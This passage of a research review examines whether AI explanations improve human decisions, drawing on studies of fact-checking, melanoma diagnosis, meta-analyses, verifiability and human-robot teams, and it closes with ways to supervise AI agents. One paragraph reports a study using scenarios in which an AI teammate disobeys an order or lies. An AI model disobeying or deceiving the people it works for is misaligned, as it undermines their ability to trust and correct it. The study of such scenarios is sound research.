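Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted either influential words or a phrase that a person had picked out. For the LSAT, it was a short argument written by a person. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right, and on the reviews they could earn an extra bonus only by being more accurate than the model.

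On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence scored 89%, higher than the model alone, and those who also saw highlighted words scored 88%. The same was true of the other two tasks: people helped by the model did better than either people or the model alone, but explanations brought no significant gain, even when a person had created them.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people did about 5% better on the model's errors when they had explanations. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those errors for themselves and learned to be wary. The results on the model's errors come from very few cases, since 84% accuracy on 50 reviews leaves eight errors and 65% on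 20 questions leaves seven. The size of the harm on wrong outputs is therefore less certain than the lack of an overall benefit.

The team also tried explanations that adapted to the model's confidence. When confidence was high, people saw the case for the model's answer. When it was low, they also saw the case for the next most likely answer. People agreed less often with the low-confidence answers, but their final accuracy didn't improve. One likely reason is that someone who rejects the model's answer to an LSAT question still has to choose among the other three.

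### Fluent reasons for wrong answers

Language models can argue for a wrong answer as smoothly as for a right one. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 online workers judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Some saw only the claim, some saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and some saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages, including its verdict:

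| | Claim only | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Claims ChatGPT got right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Claims ChatGPT got wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

Readers took about one minute per claim with the explanations, compared with two and a half with the passages. But ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, so readers with explanations would have done slightly better by copying every verdict. Nobody saw the verdicts without the reasons, so the experiment can't show how much of the over-reliance came from the reasons. Each group also had only 16 people.

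Si and colleagues tried two ways to reduce over-reliance. The first showed people ChatGPT's best case for the claim beside its best case against. The case against could be absurd. For example, ChatGPT disputed the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons by saying that it has 14, which supports the claim. The second showed the passages and the explanation together. Both worked, but neither made people more accurate than the passages alone did.

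Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, included the missing comparison. They showed 623 members of the public 12 photographs of skin and asked whether each was a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was always right on ten of the 12. Everyone saw its answer and its confidence, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's judgements without AI:

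| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap on the photograph | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Compared with no explanation, the text explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects held at other levels of AI accuracy, the text would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%, of the time. That average treats a missed melanoma and a needless visit to the doctor as equally bad. Across all groups, people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, well short of the AI's 83.3%.

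In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians identified the condition in a photograph from several hundred options. Without AI, their first suggestion was right 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was about 26 points with no explanation and 18 with the language model's explanation. A summary from MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

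Wrong AI answers barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. The difficulty of the task could also explain this, because people who are right on one case in nine have little accuracy to lose. The team also gave the task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" people among them than among the physicians. They counted people as deferential if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. This includes people who ignored the AI but couldn't diagnose those cases, so the comparison is weaker evidence of resistance to bad advice than it seems.

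In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a study with 116 clinicians, explanations in dermatologists' own terms raised the experts' confidence and trust but not their accuracy.

### The results of many experiments together

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. They converted each result to Hedges' g so they could combine different tasks. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result.

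Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies used the same design for several tasks. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

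The same team published a successor, *AutoAnalysis*, in October 2026, for which AI agents find the studies and extract the results. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and shows the same overall pattern. Augmentation was 0.53, and synergy was −0.35, based on the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone.

This time, augmentation was greater in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. This may not reverse the 2024 result, because augmentation compares the team with a person alone. As in the headline example, an explanation that only makes people more compliant will increase augmentation if the AI is better at the task than the person. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways, and the analysis did not correct for testing many such factors. Augmentation and synergy were both higher in experiments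 where the person and the AI did different parts of the work. For tasks at which the AI is clearly better, dividing the work may be more promising than explaining each answer to a person who then decides.

### When an answer is cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve a decision only if they let the person verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI just says that there is a way through, the user has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the user can check whether the line crosses a wall. This kind of explanation doesn't have to be faithful to how the program found the path, because a path found by another method and drawn afterwards is equally good evidence. Word scores, by contrast, can describe the model perfectly without helping the user tell whether a headline is true.

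Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. Explanations allowed verification in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 did not show it, and three showed it even without explanations. Such a clean split is suspicious because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification. One of the five successes is a quiz study by Feng and Boyd-Graber. Two years earlier, Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had listed that study as a failure because the AI outperformed even top players.

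Experiments that vary how much effort checking takes provide better evidence. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 people in total solved mazes with a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed the AI's wrong answers as often with explanations as without. In harder ones, explanations reduced over-reliance, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Easier-to-read explanations and larger payments for correct answers each reduced it further.

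Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh up whether checking is worth the effort. In a simplified version of this idea, a person checks an output if:

p × L > c

Checking an output is worthwhile if it takes less time than the chance of an error multiplied by the time needed to fix one. Suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time and each missed error takes five minutes to fix. Checking is then worthwhile only if it takes less than 30 seconds, so an explanation that cuts the time from two minutes to 20 seconds would lead a user who accepts every output to start checking. But if the model improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit falls to three seconds, and the same explanation no longer makes checking worthwhile. More accurate models therefore need explanations that make checking even faster, or users will miss the remaining errors.

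Later studies of language models support the distinction between reasons and evidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. Visible contradictions within an explanation also reduced over-reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) interprets these results as showing a difference between cues that make an answer easier to verify and cues that only make it look more authoritative.

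The advantage is smaller when no single passage is enough to check an answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document. Both retrieved passages and explanations by a language model made them faster without making them less accurate overall. They relied on the AI more with explanations and less with passages. For answers that combined information from several places, such as lists and summaries, they were slightly less accurate with either aid than with the document alone.

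People sometimes have to make decisions they can't yet check. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes an experiment in which 72 experts and 156 other reviewers screened 48 entries to a global health competition. Reviewers worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendations, or with its recommendations and reasons for them. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the research suggests that the reasons may have led to worse decisions than the recommendations alone. Reviewers can't look up whether a new idea will succeed, so they have little evidence to weigh against a persuasive rationale.

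### Partners that act

Unlike a system that only recommends, a robot or software agent acts while the person does their own part of the job, so any time spent on its explanations comes out of that work. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, measured this loss of time in the video game Minecraft. A person and a simulated robot worked together to build a house of 89 pieces as fast as they could. The robot gathered and crafted materials, but only the person could build. The screen always showed what the robot could see. In some rounds it also showed a short status message about the robot's current decision, or a decision tree with the rules behind that decision.

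In a first study, 48 people watched the game without playing and answered questions during interruptions. Both displays helped them understand what the robot was doing, but only the tree helped them predict what it would do next, so the tree was the better explanation when judged by people's understanding.

The result was different when 30 other people built the house. The 13 slower players, whom the team called novices, finished sooner with the status message than with no explanation, but the tree did not speed them up. The 17 faster players took longer with explanations. They also did worse when the display covered the robot's guesses about their own actions as well as its rules. Paleja and colleagues suggest that these players already had a good enough idea of how a helpful robot behaves, so reading about it only distracted them. The groups are small, and the team divided the players after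 seeing how fast they built alone. Both groups still rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations.

Explanations can also affect how people judge a teammate's conduct. In *I know this looks bad, but I can explain* (Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues, 2024), 156 people responded to scenarios in which a human or AI teammate had disobeyed an order or told a lie. An explanation raised trust in the AI when it had disobeyed, but lowered trust when it had lied. Reactions also varied with gender and ethical outlook. The study measured trust and perceived effectiveness, not how well teams performed. Lower trust in a teammate that has lied may be the right response, so a fall in trust doesn't always mean the explanation failed.

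The best results come from live displays. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, described by the National Academies, people correctly accepted and correctly rejected an agent's advice more often when the display included its reasoning. Greater compliance can't explain both improvements, since it would have made rejection worse. Also showing the agent's uncertainty helped mostly with rejection. This makes sense because a statement of uncertainty varies from case to case and can alert people to a problem with a particular piece of advice, while a fluent justification sounds the same whether the advice is good or bad. Participants did not report a higher workload.

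Other evidence on live displays is mostly positive but less clear. The National Academies cite a review of 15 studies that found benefits for operators who had lost track of what an automated system was doing. They also cite work in which information about uncertainty raised workload, and work in which people took longer to decide. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* cites Sargent and colleagues' pooled analysis of 89 experiments, which found that transparency improved error rates, speed and awareness of the situation, but may have increased over-reliance when the system was wrong.

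### Before, during or after the action

How quickly information goes out of date is a good guide to when to give it. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* distinguishes how a system works, which operators can learn in advance, from the changing situation, which they need constant updates on. A drone operator could learn in training that the camera performs badly in fog, but would need a live display to know when the drone is entering fog.

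In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts making decisions with an agent under time pressure requested explanations only occasionally, usually when the agent disagreed with their own first decision. They found the explanations useful mostly in retrospect. In one version of the task, the agent decided so fast that all the experts felt overwhelmed, and they felt they had learned more from watching it than from reading its explanations.

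Such findings support showing explanations only when there is a reason to. The review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* concludes that teams often prefer an AI that doesn't explain continuously. It recommends triggering explanations under conditions such as low confidence, a complex situation or a high-risk action. However, a trigger based on low confidence misses errors that the model makes with high confidence.

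When there is time to think, it may matter whether the person or the AI judges first. Half of the participants in Xu and colleagues' experiments made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's answer from the start. Final accuracy was about the same, but among physicians who read the language model's explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. This takes up some of the time that the AI was supposed to save, so it suits a difficult diagnosis better than a queue of routine cases.

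### The gaps of 2022

The National Academies' committee listed open research questions about explanations in teams of people and AI. Three bear directly on decisions: how to adapt explanations to the person receiving them, how to explain changes in a system that keeps learning, and how to raise trust only where it is warranted.

There is good evidence that an explanation's effect depends on who receives it, but much less that software can successfully adapt explanations to each person. The dermatology and Minecraft studies both suggest that an explanation which helps a novice may do nothing for an expert, or slow them down. Designers can respond by giving the public and clinicians different displays. Automatic adaptation is harder because the software has to estimate what a person knows from their behaviour. Xu and colleagues found that the people who deferred to the AI had been less accurate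 to begin with, so those who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. They propose that software ask such users how confident they are, or request a second human opinion, but they didn't test this.

Explaining how a system has changed has received the least attention. The committee wanted ways to show users quickly how and when a system's behaviour had changed, perhaps by comparison with what they already understood. Tools can now describe the differences between two versions of a language model, but they are meant for developers. The robot in Minecraft came closest to the committee's problem, because it switched to new rules in each of five phases and the tree always showed the current ones. But its programmers had written all the rules in advance, and the display didn't point out what was new. An experiment could address this gap by having people learn to work with one version of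 a model, giving them an update with or without an explanation of the changes, and then asking them to decide on cases that the two versions handle differently.

Calibrating trust has attracted by far the most work, but most remedies make people rely on AI more or less overall instead of more selectively. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper about people who supervise AI, cites studies in which arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, the rejection of correct outputs. Either error can be the bigger problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe over-reliance as the most frequent error in experiments, but *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review that found under-reliance to be more common. In that paper's own question-answering experiment, people missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and the AI misled them on 1.7%, so a warning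 that made them more sceptical could easily have done more harm than good.

All three gaps are wider for people who supervise AI agents. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so a supervisor who accepts every run will approve a mistake in about two out of five runs. Reading every step would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites a study in which showing the steps of a workflow reduced blind over-reliance but risked under-reliance. Even the redesigned display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* didn't make people meaningfully more accurate.

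The research on verification suggests giving supervisors something they can check in seconds, such as the exact list of files an agent is about to delete, shown beside the user's instruction. If the action can't be undone, supervisors need to see the list before the agent acts, because a later explanation can only help with future runs.
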